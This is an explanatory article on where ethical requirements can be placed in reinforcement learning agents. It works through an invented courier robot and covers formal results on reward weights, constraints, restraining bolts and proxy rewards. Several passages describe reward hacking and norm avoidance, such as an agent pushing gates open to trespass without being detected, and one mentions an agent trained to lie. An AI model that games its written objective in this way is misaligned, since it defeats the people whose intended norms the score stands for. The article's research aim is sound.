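# Where ethical requirements are placed inside a reinforcement learning agent

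## The parts of a reinforcement learning agent and six places for an ethical requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its later scores. The score usually measures only how well the agent does the task, so the agent can become very good at it in ways that people object to. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines can behave ethically, have therefore put ethical requirements into the score, the list of actions open to the agent, a monitor attached after training, and several other components. A requirement's placement is the component in which it takes effect. Two agents with the same requirement in different placements can behave differently, especially when something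 goes wrong.

### The agent and its loop

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, defines it by four elements: a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An action's outcome may be uncertain. In one example from the thesis, an action keeps the agent in the same state 95% of the time and moves it to a new state the other 5%, so the agent learns little from one trial.

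In an invented example, a courier robot at a fork can deliver its parcel by crossing a private garden or by taking the road. Task return is the sum of rewards for the job itself, excluding any ethical reward or penalty. The garden route has a task return of 10 but violates a norm against trespass once, while the road has a task return of 7 and involves no violation. Both outcomes are certain.

On longer tasks designers usually discount later rewards. The discounted return is

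G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. The agent thus has a mild reason to hurry. For the courier γ is 1, and the return is a plain sum.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A value function estimates future return. The most important version here is Q(s,a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Once the courier has learned its job, Q(fork, garden) is 10 and Q(fork, road) is 7, so an agent that maximises task return will always cross the garden.

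One pass through the loop has five steps. The robot observes its state: at the fork, parcel on board. It evaluates the two actions by looking up or computing their Q values. It chooses, mostly the action with the higher value, though in training it also picks at random now and then, since otherwise it would never find out about routes that it currently rates low. It acts, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. Then it updates its estimates. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the update is

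Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in each update. If the courier starts with an estimate of 0 for the garden and α is one half, the first crossing raises the estimate to 5, the second raises it to 7.5, and further crossings bring it closer to 10.

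Some agents use an actor-critic method, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as having two neural networks. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates values. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor.

Engineers often switch off updating when training ends. The agent in use still observes, evaluates, chooses and acts, but it no longer learns. A requirement that enters only through the update then has no effect beyond what the agent has already learned from it.

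### Where the six placements act

| Placement | What it is | Step of the loop | Training or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term | An ethical bonus or penalty on top of the task reward | Updating | Training |
| Cost constraint | A separate count of violations whose expected total must stay under a stated limit while the agent maximises task return | Updating | Training |
| Action mask | A rule that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses | Choosing | Both |
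| Value-function prior | An initial bias in the agent's estimates of how good actions are, which later learning can overwrite | Evaluating | From the start of training; in use only as far as it survives |
| Ethical critic | A separate module that estimates how ethically good or bad an action and its consequences are | Evaluating, and updating where its estimates train the actor | Training; also use, if the agent consults it when choosing |
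| Post-hoc policy filter | A component that changes or replaces the choices of an already trained policy | Between choosing and acting | Use |

The reward term is the oldest and simplest idea in the table. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) is an early example, in which the agent receives additional reward when a policy built from human data marks its move as ethically relevant. Much of the appeal is that the learning algorithm doesn't change. A cost constraint counts violations separately from reward. A limit of 0.01 expected violations per delivery would let the courier cross the garden on one trip in a hundred on average, and the designer wouldn't have to choose a reward penalty for trespassing.

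An action mask leaves the courier at the fork with only one available action, taking the road. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites a distinction by Krasowski and colleagues between masking, action replacement and projection. Action replacement substitutes a permitted action for the forbidden one the agent picked, while projection moves the agent's choice to a nearby permitted action. On their account, safety can take priority when the agent acts while the underlying policy keeps learning. A mask or an action-replacing monitor counts as a shield when engineers compute it from a model of the environment so that a formal safety property holds.

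With a value-function prior, the courier would begin with a low value estimate for the garden, which experience may later raise. Designers can avoid this with an action-value penalty, which is deducted from an action's estimated value each time the agent chooses and is not overwritten by learning. Like the prior, the penalty acts on the value function, but it applies in use as well as in training.

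A pure post-hoc filter leaves training unchanged, but some filters depend on preparation during training. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) had an agent explicitly learn an undesirable behaviour, lying, so that they could suppress it after training.

These six places are not the only possible ones. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) describes a system that learns one policy from rewards and another from ethical examples, with a parameter that lets the designer adjust the balance between them. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) discusses a method that pulls the learned policy towards a template of virtuous behaviour by subtracting a penalty for distance from the template. This penalty resembles a reward term, but it applies to the policy's action probabilities rather than to events in the world. The paper also sketches a layered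 agent that first applies a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints and then chooses between two ethical policies. Designers can combine placements, but a result for one layer needs further argument before it applies to the whole agent.

### Specifying a norm and placing it

Every placement depends on a violation detector, a rule or classifier that decides whether an action or event breaks a norm. A norm is a statement that something is required, forbidden or permitted, sometimes only under certain conditions. Turning a norm into a detector is a separate task.

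Alcaraz does it in two stages, in an environment where each state is labelled with the plain facts that hold there. Constitutive norms turn these into social facts. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless the person manages the shop. Regulative norms then forbid, require or permit conduct. For the courier, coordinates inside a certain boundary count as being on private land, being there without the owner's permission counts as trespass, and a regulative norm forbids trespass. The detector applies these norms in order and returns 1 or 0.

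Where that verdict goes is a separate decision, and three architectures that Alcaraz builds on place it differently. In AJAR, a set of judges weighs arguments for and against what the agent has just done, and a function merges their scores with the task reward, so the verdict becomes a reward term. In Neufeld's norm-guided agent, the count of violations trains a second Q function, an ethical critic that predicts future violations. The agent first sets aside actions whose predicted violations exceed a threshold, then takes the best of the rest for the task. Jiminy is an advisor that models the views of several stakeholders, such as a family, a manufacturer and the legal system. It outputs a list of actions that the agent may perform, which serves as a mask or a filter. Alcaraz uses an adjusted version of Jiminy's reasoning to detect violations for an agent of Neufeld's type, so reasoning about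 norms designed for one placement can be adapted for another.

Designers can also train the detector on examples. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, a teacher supplies positive and negative examples of behaviour. For instance, parents may not want a film recommender to offer certain films to children, no matter how well those films would score.

The placement determines when the detector has to judge an action. With a reward term or a cost constraint, the detector can check where the robot is after it has moved. With a mask or a filter, it has to judge the action beforehand by predicting what the action will lead to. Alcaraz criticises Jiminy on this point because it selects actions before execution and has no means of handling uncertainty, and can therefore produce short-sighted behaviour.

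Placing an ethical requirement correctly does not fix a mistake in its specification. If the map puts the garden fence a metre from where it stands, a perfect mask enforces the boundary in the wrong place. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, examine a more extreme case, a toy problem by Abel and colleagues called "Cake or Death". The agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask. Baking earns 1 in one possible state, and killing earns 3 in the other. The optimal policy is to ask first and act on the answer, so in the second state the agent kills three people. Abel and colleagues may have meant the example as a joke, but the fault it shows is in the norm, since the learning works as designed and the reward is where they wanted it.

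### Four questions about a placement

A guarantee is a claim about violations that holds whenever certain stated assumptions hold. The strongest kind rules out every violation, both in training and in use. Weaker ones cover only the finished agent, limit the expected number of violations, or establish only that an optimal policy would comply, which is little help if the agent has not found an optimal policy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites algorithms by Skalse and colleagues, for objectives in strict order of priority, that provably converge under stated assumptions but do not guarantee safety during learning. A valid proof establishes a guarantee. If all the assumptions hold, a single violation refutes a guarantee of no violations, while a limit on the expected number is refuted only if the average over many runs is clearly above it.

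Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward in a way its designers did not intend. To detect it, an evaluator needs a second measure of violations that was not used in training, such as human review of recorded episodes. If the agent's own score improves while the independent count of violations stays flat or rises, the agent is hacking. The same test applies to a mask or a filter, with the written rule in place of the reward. Alcaraz describes a related failure, norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around the norms, for instance by creating an exception so that a norm no longer applies. If the courier's detector treats an open gate as permission to enter, a robot that learns to push gates open can trespass repeatedly without the detector recording a violation.

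Interpretability concerns whether a person can find the ethical requirement inside the agent and read it correctly. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a survey that distinguishes interpretability from justification, two ideas that are often confused: a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations, while a justification gives the reason why a decision is a good one. To test their reading of the relevant component, people can use it to predict the agent's choices in new cases, or alter the component and check whether behaviour changes as the reading implies. Knoks and Slavkovik expect problems wherever ethics is represented as a single number, because moral reasons come in different kinds and a single sum can represent only one. They object in particular to rewards that combine points for the task with moral penalties, because this leaves no separate moral standard for judging the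 behaviour right or wrong.

The last question is what the agent does in unfamiliar situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, and its effect can be measured by comparing violations and task return before and after the shift. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments. The courier might meet a garden it has never visited in a town it knows, or it might move to a country where anyone may walk across private land. The second change can alter the norm itself, and then an agent that behaves exactly as before may be making a mistake. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules and constraints are brittle in novel contexts and that rewards encourage gaming. They make both claims as a critique of the field and don't measure them, so the claims still need testing.

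### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untried ones, but it cannot show that a real robot's sensors and maps meet those assumptions. An experiment can show how often violations occur and how much compliance reduces task return, but only for the environments, algorithms and settings that the researchers chose. Comparing placements is harder. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review, found that researchers modify the reward function more often than any other component, and that different teams shared very few test settings. Most experiments compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethical requirements. Doing better than that baseline shows that a placement has an effect, but not whether another placement would have worked better.

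Directly inspecting an agent's weights, values, rules or stated reasons can reveal problems that a count of violations would miss, such as a courier that keeps to the road only because the garden was muddy throughout its training. An inspector can also misread a component, which is why predictions and alterations matter. Field reports cover systems used among real people and record failures that no designer thought to test for, but they seldom include a comparison group and depend on somebody noticing and reporting the failure. A deployed system also usually has several safeguards at once, which makes it hard to credit or blame any single placement.

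## Formal results on ethics as a term in the reward

With a reward term, the agent weighs the ethical requirement against its job. In the simplest form it maximises

R = R_task + w·R_eth

where R_task is the ordinary reward, R_eth is an ethical score, and the weight w fixes the rate of exchange between them. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the branch that works with several rewards at once, call this linear scalarisation.

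Suppose R_eth is −1 for each trespass that the violation detector reports and 0 otherwise. The garden route then gives the courier a reward of 10 − w and the road gives 7, so the road is better only if the weight w exceeds 3. A fully trained courier therefore still trespasses as before when w is 2.9, but stops when w is 3.1.

If the detector catches only a quarter of violations, the average penalty for a crossing is w/4, so the weight must exceed 12. False alarms raise the required weight further. If the detector reports trespass on a fraction p of garden trips and a fraction q of road trips, the weight must exceed 3/(p − q). With p at 0.25 and q at 0.15, it must exceed 30. Once q reaches p, no weight works, because the average penalty is at least as high on the road as in the garden. The formula assumes that the errors are random. Where the courier can exploit a blind spot, as with the open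 gate, a heavier penalty gives it more reason to do so.

In this example, 3 is the task return the courier gives up by complying. Designers of a real agent seldom know this figure because it depends on policies that nobody has computed yet.

### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, showed how to calculate a sufficient weight. They first define the ethical reward, R_eth. In their formalism, a moral value has two parts: a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and a function that scores each action from −1 to 1 by how far it promotes the value. They include the function because some good actions go beyond duty. The normative reward R_N deducts 1 for each norm that a step violates. The evaluative reward R_E gives praiseworthy actions their positive score and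 everything else 0. R_eth is the sum of R_N and R_E.

The task reward and the ethical reward stay separate at this stage, so each step returns a pair of numbers, and the environment is a multi-objective Markov decision process. A policy is ethical if its expected total of R_N is 0 and its expected total of R_E is as high as any policy can achieve. An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy has a higher task return. The embedding problem is to find the smallest w for which every policy that maximises R_task + w·R_eth is ethical-optimal.

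The calculation has three steps. An algorithm called Convex Hull Value Iteration first finds the convex hull, which contains every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. The designer then picks out the hull policy with the highest ethical value, E\*, and the runner-up, E′, together with their task values T\* and T′. The weight must satisfy

w > (T′ − T\*) / (E\* − E′)

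in every state. The remaining policies on the hull don't matter, because the runner-up is the last one that the ethical-optimal policy overtakes as w rises.

Their demonstration is the public civility game. An agent walking to its destination finds rubbish in its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin. Reaching the destination earns 20 and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent has an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin has one of 1. Three policies lie on the hull:

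| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold is (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7. The ethical value of the third policy is 0.24 rather than 1 because the discount factor is 0.7, and 0.7⁴ is 0.24. The required weight therefore depends on the discount factor as well as on moral views.

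Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained a Q-learning agent for 5,000 iterations. Its values settled within 1,500 episodes, and it learned to use the bin. They report a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical value of 2.4 for this run, but the calculation gives 7.1 and 0.24. These look like misplaced decimal points, since a weight of 0.71 would have made the Unethical policy optimal. The run illustrates the theorem in one very small world and provides little evidence about larger ones.

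The theorem covers any finite Markov decision process in which at least one ethical policy exists. Its proof compares the ethical-optimal policy with an unethical one that has a higher task return. The unethical policy scores higher when all the weight is on the task, and the ethical-optimal policy scores higher when all of it is on ethics, so the scores must cross at some weight in between. An ethical weight above the highest such crossing is enough to make the ethical-optimal policy outscore every unethical one. Finiteness matters because the crossings might rise without limit if there were infinitely many policies. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) contains a matching proposition for an agent that learns separate Q functions for its task and for compliance, then chooses actions using a suitably weighted sum of the two.

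The theorem assumes that an ethical policy exists, which is a strong assumption. Such a policy must have an expected R_N of exactly 0, so if a gust of wind may blow the courier over the fence on either route, no policy qualifies and the theorem doesn't apply. The same policy must also be as praiseworthy as possible. Suppose the courier can earn two evaluative rewards of 1 by rescuing two people, but has to trespass once to reach them. No policy then meets both conditions. The ethical total for the rescue is +1, so a large ethical weight encourages the courier to trespass. Many people would approve of this, but it means the norm against trespassing is no longer absolute.

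Computing the convex hull exactly already yields the ethical-optimal policy, so in a small environment the training that follows is redundant. In a large environment, where the hull can't be computed exactly, designers have to estimate the weight.

### When training stops short of the optimum

The theorem describes optimal policies, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that the agent needs a learning algorithm capable of finding one. Q-learning will find one in a small environment, given enough trials, but large neural networks are not guaranteed to.

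The smallest sufficient weight also leaves almost no margin for error. In the civility game with w at 7.1, the Ethical policy scores about 2.29 and the Regimented policy about 2.28, so a learner within 1% of the best possible score may still have learned the wrong policy. The same problem arises with the courier, whose expected score is 7 − (w − 3)p if it crosses the garden with probability p. If it scores 0.1 below the optimum, it crosses on every trip when w is 3.1, but on only about one trip in 270 when w is 30.

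This is a good reason to set the weight well above the minimum, but heavy penalties also increase the effect of the detector's mistakes. With w at 30, a detector that reports every real trespass but raises a false alarm on a quarter of road trips lowers the road's average score to −0.5, so the courier does best by staying at the depot.

The guarantee covers at most the trained agent. No weight prevents violations during training, because the agent learns about a penalty by incurring it. For example, a courier may already value the garden at 10 when its designers introduce a penalty of 5. With a learning rate of one half, its estimate falls to 7.5 after one more crossing and to 6.25 after a second, and the road looks better only after the second. Random exploration adds further crossings.

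### Shaping rewards that cancel out

To speed up learning, designers often add shaping, a small extra reward for steps in the right direction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state of high potential, it loses on leaving, so the extra reward over a whole episode depends only on the starting state, provided that final states have a potential of 0. They also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

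Potential-based shaping therefore cannot impose a norm that lowers task return. If the garden has a potential of −5 and every other place has 0, the courier loses 5 on entering and regains 5 on leaving, so the trip is still worth 10. Shaping or a low initial Q value may delay the courier in learning that going through the garden earns more reward, but a fully trained courier will trespass. A penalty can change its final behaviour only if it isn't refunded.

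### Compromises that no weight selects

No setting of linear weights can select a policy off the convex hull, yet some of these policies are reasonable. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort. One of its policies is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. But it lies inside the hull, between two neighbouring policies, and for every weighting one of those two scores higher.

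The same problem arises if the courier has a third route, a strip along the edge of the garden with a task return of 8. If the designers count the strip as half a violation, its score is 8 − w/2. The garden wins when w is below 3, and the road wins when w is above 3. At exactly 3, those two tie at 7 and the strip scores 6.5. The strip never wins, though some people would consider it the best compromise. Trying many weights doesn't help. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that such a sweep can recover only points on the hull.

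This limit doesn't affect the embedding theorem, because the ethical-optimal policy has the highest ethical value. That puts it at the end of the hull, where a large enough ethical weight always makes it optimal. The difficulty arises when designers want an intermediate balance.

A courier could also toss a coin between the garden and the road. It would average a task return of 8.5 and half a violation per trip. Those averages beat the strip, but about half the trips would involve a full trespass. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people care about the average or about each trip. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company that wants to neglect neither of its two clients. A policy that picks one client at random for each episode is fair on average but leaves the other with nothing in every episode. With linear weights, the average and per-episode criteria always agree,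 so a linear reward term cannot express a preference for fairness within each episode.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* notes that mean return and mean violations depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. An evaluator who looks only at these means can't tell an agent trained to behave well in every episode from one trained to behave well on average. To tell them apart, the evaluator also needs the spread of results across episodes.

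A non-linear penalty can make the agent choose the strip. If the designers square each trip's violation total before applying the weight w, the three routes score 10 − w, 8 − w/4 and 7, and the strip scores highest for any w between about 2.7 and 4. But a trip's total depends on its history, which the standard reward function does not take as an input.

### What a reward without memory cannot express

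A Markov reward depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can specify. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and found some of each kind that no Markov reward captures.

Suppose the courier goes out in the morning and returns in the evening, each time by Elm Street or Oak Street, and should use the same street both times to disturb only one set of residents. Its state records the time of day but not the street it took earlier. If Elm–Elm and Oak–Oak are both optimal, then either street is an optimal choice in the morning, and either is optimal in the evening. Any reward that makes both of these routes optimal therefore makes Elm–Oak optimal too.

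Such gaps are common even in tiny environments. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined an environment with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and they used software to find that reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings.

Skalse and Abate (2023) extended the negative results in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. They found that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and most "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the courier has a modal task if it is told never to enter a place it could not get back from.

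This is consistent with the embedding theorem, which expresses a strict priority as a single reward, because the theorem only requires that the reward produce the right best policy. Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies. Under strict priority, a policy with slightly fewer expected violations ranks higher however much task return it sacrifices, and no finite weight can guarantee that ranking if the difference in violations can be arbitrarily small.

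### Norms about sequences of events

The two-street problem disappears if the courier's state includes the street it took in the morning. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) generalizes this remedy into a method named after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. The designer writes the requirement as a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which has operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". A program converts the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and whose current state records how far the sequence has satisfied the formula.

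Suppose a courier that has trespassed must ring the owner's bell before it finishes the delivery. The automaton needs three states: no trespass, bell owed, and bell rung. At each step the courier observes its location and the automaton's state, then acts. Resulting events, such as entering the garden or ringing the bell, update the automaton's state. If the delivery ends while the bell is still owed, the courier receives a penalty. Ordinary Q-learning works on these pairs of location and automaton state because each pair contains all the history that matters to the norm. De Giacomo and colleagues proved more generally that learning with rewards for temporal formulas reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state, and that an optimal policy for one problem is optimal for the other.

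In their design, the agent doesn't have to perceive everything the norm covers. For example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt, a separate process with its own sensors, rewards it for giving every guest exactly one drink and one snack and no alcohol to minors. The robot cannot identify guests or remember whom it has served. It receives only the automaton's state and the extra reward from the bolt. But the proof assumes that the next event is predictable from the robot's own state, the automaton's state and the action. A robot that meets new guests at every party and cannot tell a child from an adult doesn't satisfy that condition.

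The method has other drawbacks. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not address how large the extra reward should be. They showed that agents can learn to follow such rules, such as clearing the bricks in the video game Breakout from left to right. But they chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy consistent with the rule, so these runs can't be used to estimate how often the method works.

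Rewarding compliance can also backfire. A conditional norm such as "if you are at a tree, don't cut wood" is satisfied at every step spent away from trees, so a restraining bolt that rewards compliance also rewards the agent for passing the time. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives the example of a merchant who gathers resources, sells them at a market, and has to get past bandits on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward for compliance works, because it must exceed 103.14 to stop the merchant from cutting wood and stay below 59.99 to stop the merchant from lingering among the bandits to collect reward for not cutting any.

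Their solution is to describe the violation instead and penalize it. For a duty α that applies whenever β holds, the formula is ◇(β ∧ ¬α), which means that at some point β holds and α does not. An agent then gains nothing by prolonging a situation in which the norm doesn't apply. The approach also handles exceptions and duties that arise only after a violation, like the courier's duty to ring the bell. But designers still had to set the size of each penalty by trial and error.

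*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) combines this line of work with ethical embedding. It treats each norm as a separate objective, ranks the norms by priority, and adapts the convex-hull calculation to derive penalties that enforce the ranking. Optimal policies are then guaranteed to minimise violations in order of priority, even when some violation is unavoidable. As with the original embedding, the guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it may not hold if training is incomplete.

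### When a written reward is hackable

The results so far assume that R_eth correctly represents the ethical requirement. Skalse and colleagues studied what can happen when it doesn't. They call the written reward a proxy and the reward that the designers really care about the true reward. With J for expected return, the two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

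The proxy and true rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

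Their main theorem shows that when the agent may use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in visit counts, the (discounted) number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward points in one direction in the space of visit counts. If the two directions differ, some change in visit counts raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies fill the space densely enough to make that change available. Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't remove the problem. But with a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

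The three-route courier shows how little error it takes. Let a violation truly cost 5 while the written penalty is 4. Compare the strip with a policy that takes the garden on 90% of trips and the road on the rest:

| | Written score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Strip | 6 | 5.5 |
| Garden 90%, road 10% | 6.1 | 5.2 |

A courier that moves from the first policy to the second improves its written score but behaves worse. The road still scores highest under both rewards, at 7. The pair of rewards is hackable even though both have the correct optimum. The problem occurs among the intermediate policies, and incomplete training may leave the agent with one of them.

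Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider it too strict, and they propose an alternative in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, such as the system already in use, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over what that policy does. Hacking has occurred if the policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition to prove that its repaired reward is not hackable. Under the original definition, almost no proxy could be proved unhackable.

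A detector that misses most trespasses can fail even the milder test. Suppose the true penalty for a trespass is 5, but the detector reports only one trespass in four, so the written penalty averages 1.25. The reference courier takes the road on 80% of trips, takes the garden on 10%, and fails to deliver on 10%, which scores 0. The written and true scores are strongly correlated, at about 0.87. But the garden has the highest written score, 8.75, while its true score is 5, below the reference courier's average of 6.1. The correlation comes mostly from failed deliveries, which score 0 under both rewards. It hides the fact that the two rewards rank the road and the garden differently, which is the one comparison the norm was about.

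### Whether one number is enough

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that maximising a scalar reward, a single number per step, is sufficient to explain intelligence and the abilities that go with it. On this view, a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives or a cautious attitude to risk, and an agent in a rich environment will develop whatever skills it needs to maximise reward, including social ones. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replied that an agent with several explicit objectives can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, whereas a scalar agent is committed to one set of trade-offs. It also argued that scalar reward creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour even where it does produce intelligence.

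Part of this dispute depends on what counts as the state. Many of the preferences that a Markov reward can't express become expressible once the state includes enough history, as restraining bolts show, and a defender of scalar reward can fairly say that it handles those cases. But adding history makes the state larger and learning slower. It also doesn't help with a modal requirement, because what the agent could have done is not part of its history.

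There is also a moral objection. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) observes that putting ethics in the reward tends to align with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues intend their formalism to suit duty-based theories as well, and their penalties attach to actions. But the agent adds those penalties to its other rewards, so a prohibition is absolute only while the ethical weight exceeds any task reward the agent could gain by breaking it. If a new kind of delivery made crossing the garden worth 40 more than taking the road, a courier trained with a weight of 30 would learn to cross the garden.

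Ethical embedding falls between the two positions. The agent learns from one number, as Silver and colleagues advocate, but the designers can calculate the right weight only because they keep the task and the ethics separate before combining them. If the norm or the task changes, the designers need the two separate values again, but the trained agent has learned only their sum.

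## Formal results on ethics as a cost constraint

A cost constraint keeps the task and the ethical requirement separate throughout training. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) define it in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, it adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own limit. With a single norm, the problem is

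maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected task return, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. Here the cost is 1 for each violation that the detector reports and 0 otherwise. A policy that stays within the limit is feasible.

Suppose the courier makes one delivery a day and is allowed an average of 0.5 violations a day. If it crosses the garden with probability p, its average return is 7 + 3p and its expected number of violations is p. The return rises with p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.5 and an average return of 8.5. This is the coin-tossing policy, which was a doubtful compromise in the discussion of reward terms but is optimal under this constraint.

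A guarantee about expected cost therefore limits how often violations happen, but it does not rule out any particular violation or control how violations cluster. On a longer round with many gardens, a courier that trespassed ten times on one day in twenty would also average 0.5 trespasses a day.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on violations and adjust it. The Lagrangian is

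L(π,λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per violation. For the courier,

L = 7 + 3p − λ(p − 0.5) = 7 + 0.5λ + (3 − λ)p

When λ is below 3, the best choice is p = 1, and L is 10 − 0.5λ. When λ is above 3, the best choice is p = 0, and L is 7 + 0.5λ. In both cases L is at least the best feasible return, because the added term never lowers the value of a feasible policy. The most informative of these upper bounds is the lowest, which occurs at λ = 3, where both expressions equal 8.5, the constrained optimum. The multiplier also measures how much return is lost by enforcing the norm, since raising the limit by 0.1 would raise the average return by 0.3.

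Designers don't have to know that the right price is 3. After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the observed number of violations and η is a step size. Let λ start at 0 and η be 0.8, and let the courier always take the best route at the current price. Each garden day raises λ by 0.4. After eight such days λ is 3.2, so the courier takes the road, which lowers λ to 2.8 and sends it back to the garden the next day. From then on it alternates. Its long-run average is half a violation a day, but the first eight days contain eight violations where the limit would allow four.

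The courier never has the optimal policy during this process. It always crosses or never crosses, depending on the current value of the multiplier λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. The paper proves that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers satisfies every limit in its long-run average with probability 1, and that its expected task return comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step can deviate from its limit. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare and that the agent can estimate its costs without bias. The theorem covers the running average but not the policy in place when training stops. For example, the courier trespasses every day if engineers freeze its multiplier at λ = 2.8.

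Their remedy is to treat the multiplier λ as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for every value of λ. After training, its network stays fixed, but λ keeps changing and records how far the agent has gone over budget. Another option is to choose at random among all the policies produced during training, but this requires storing them all.

### Constrained policy optimization

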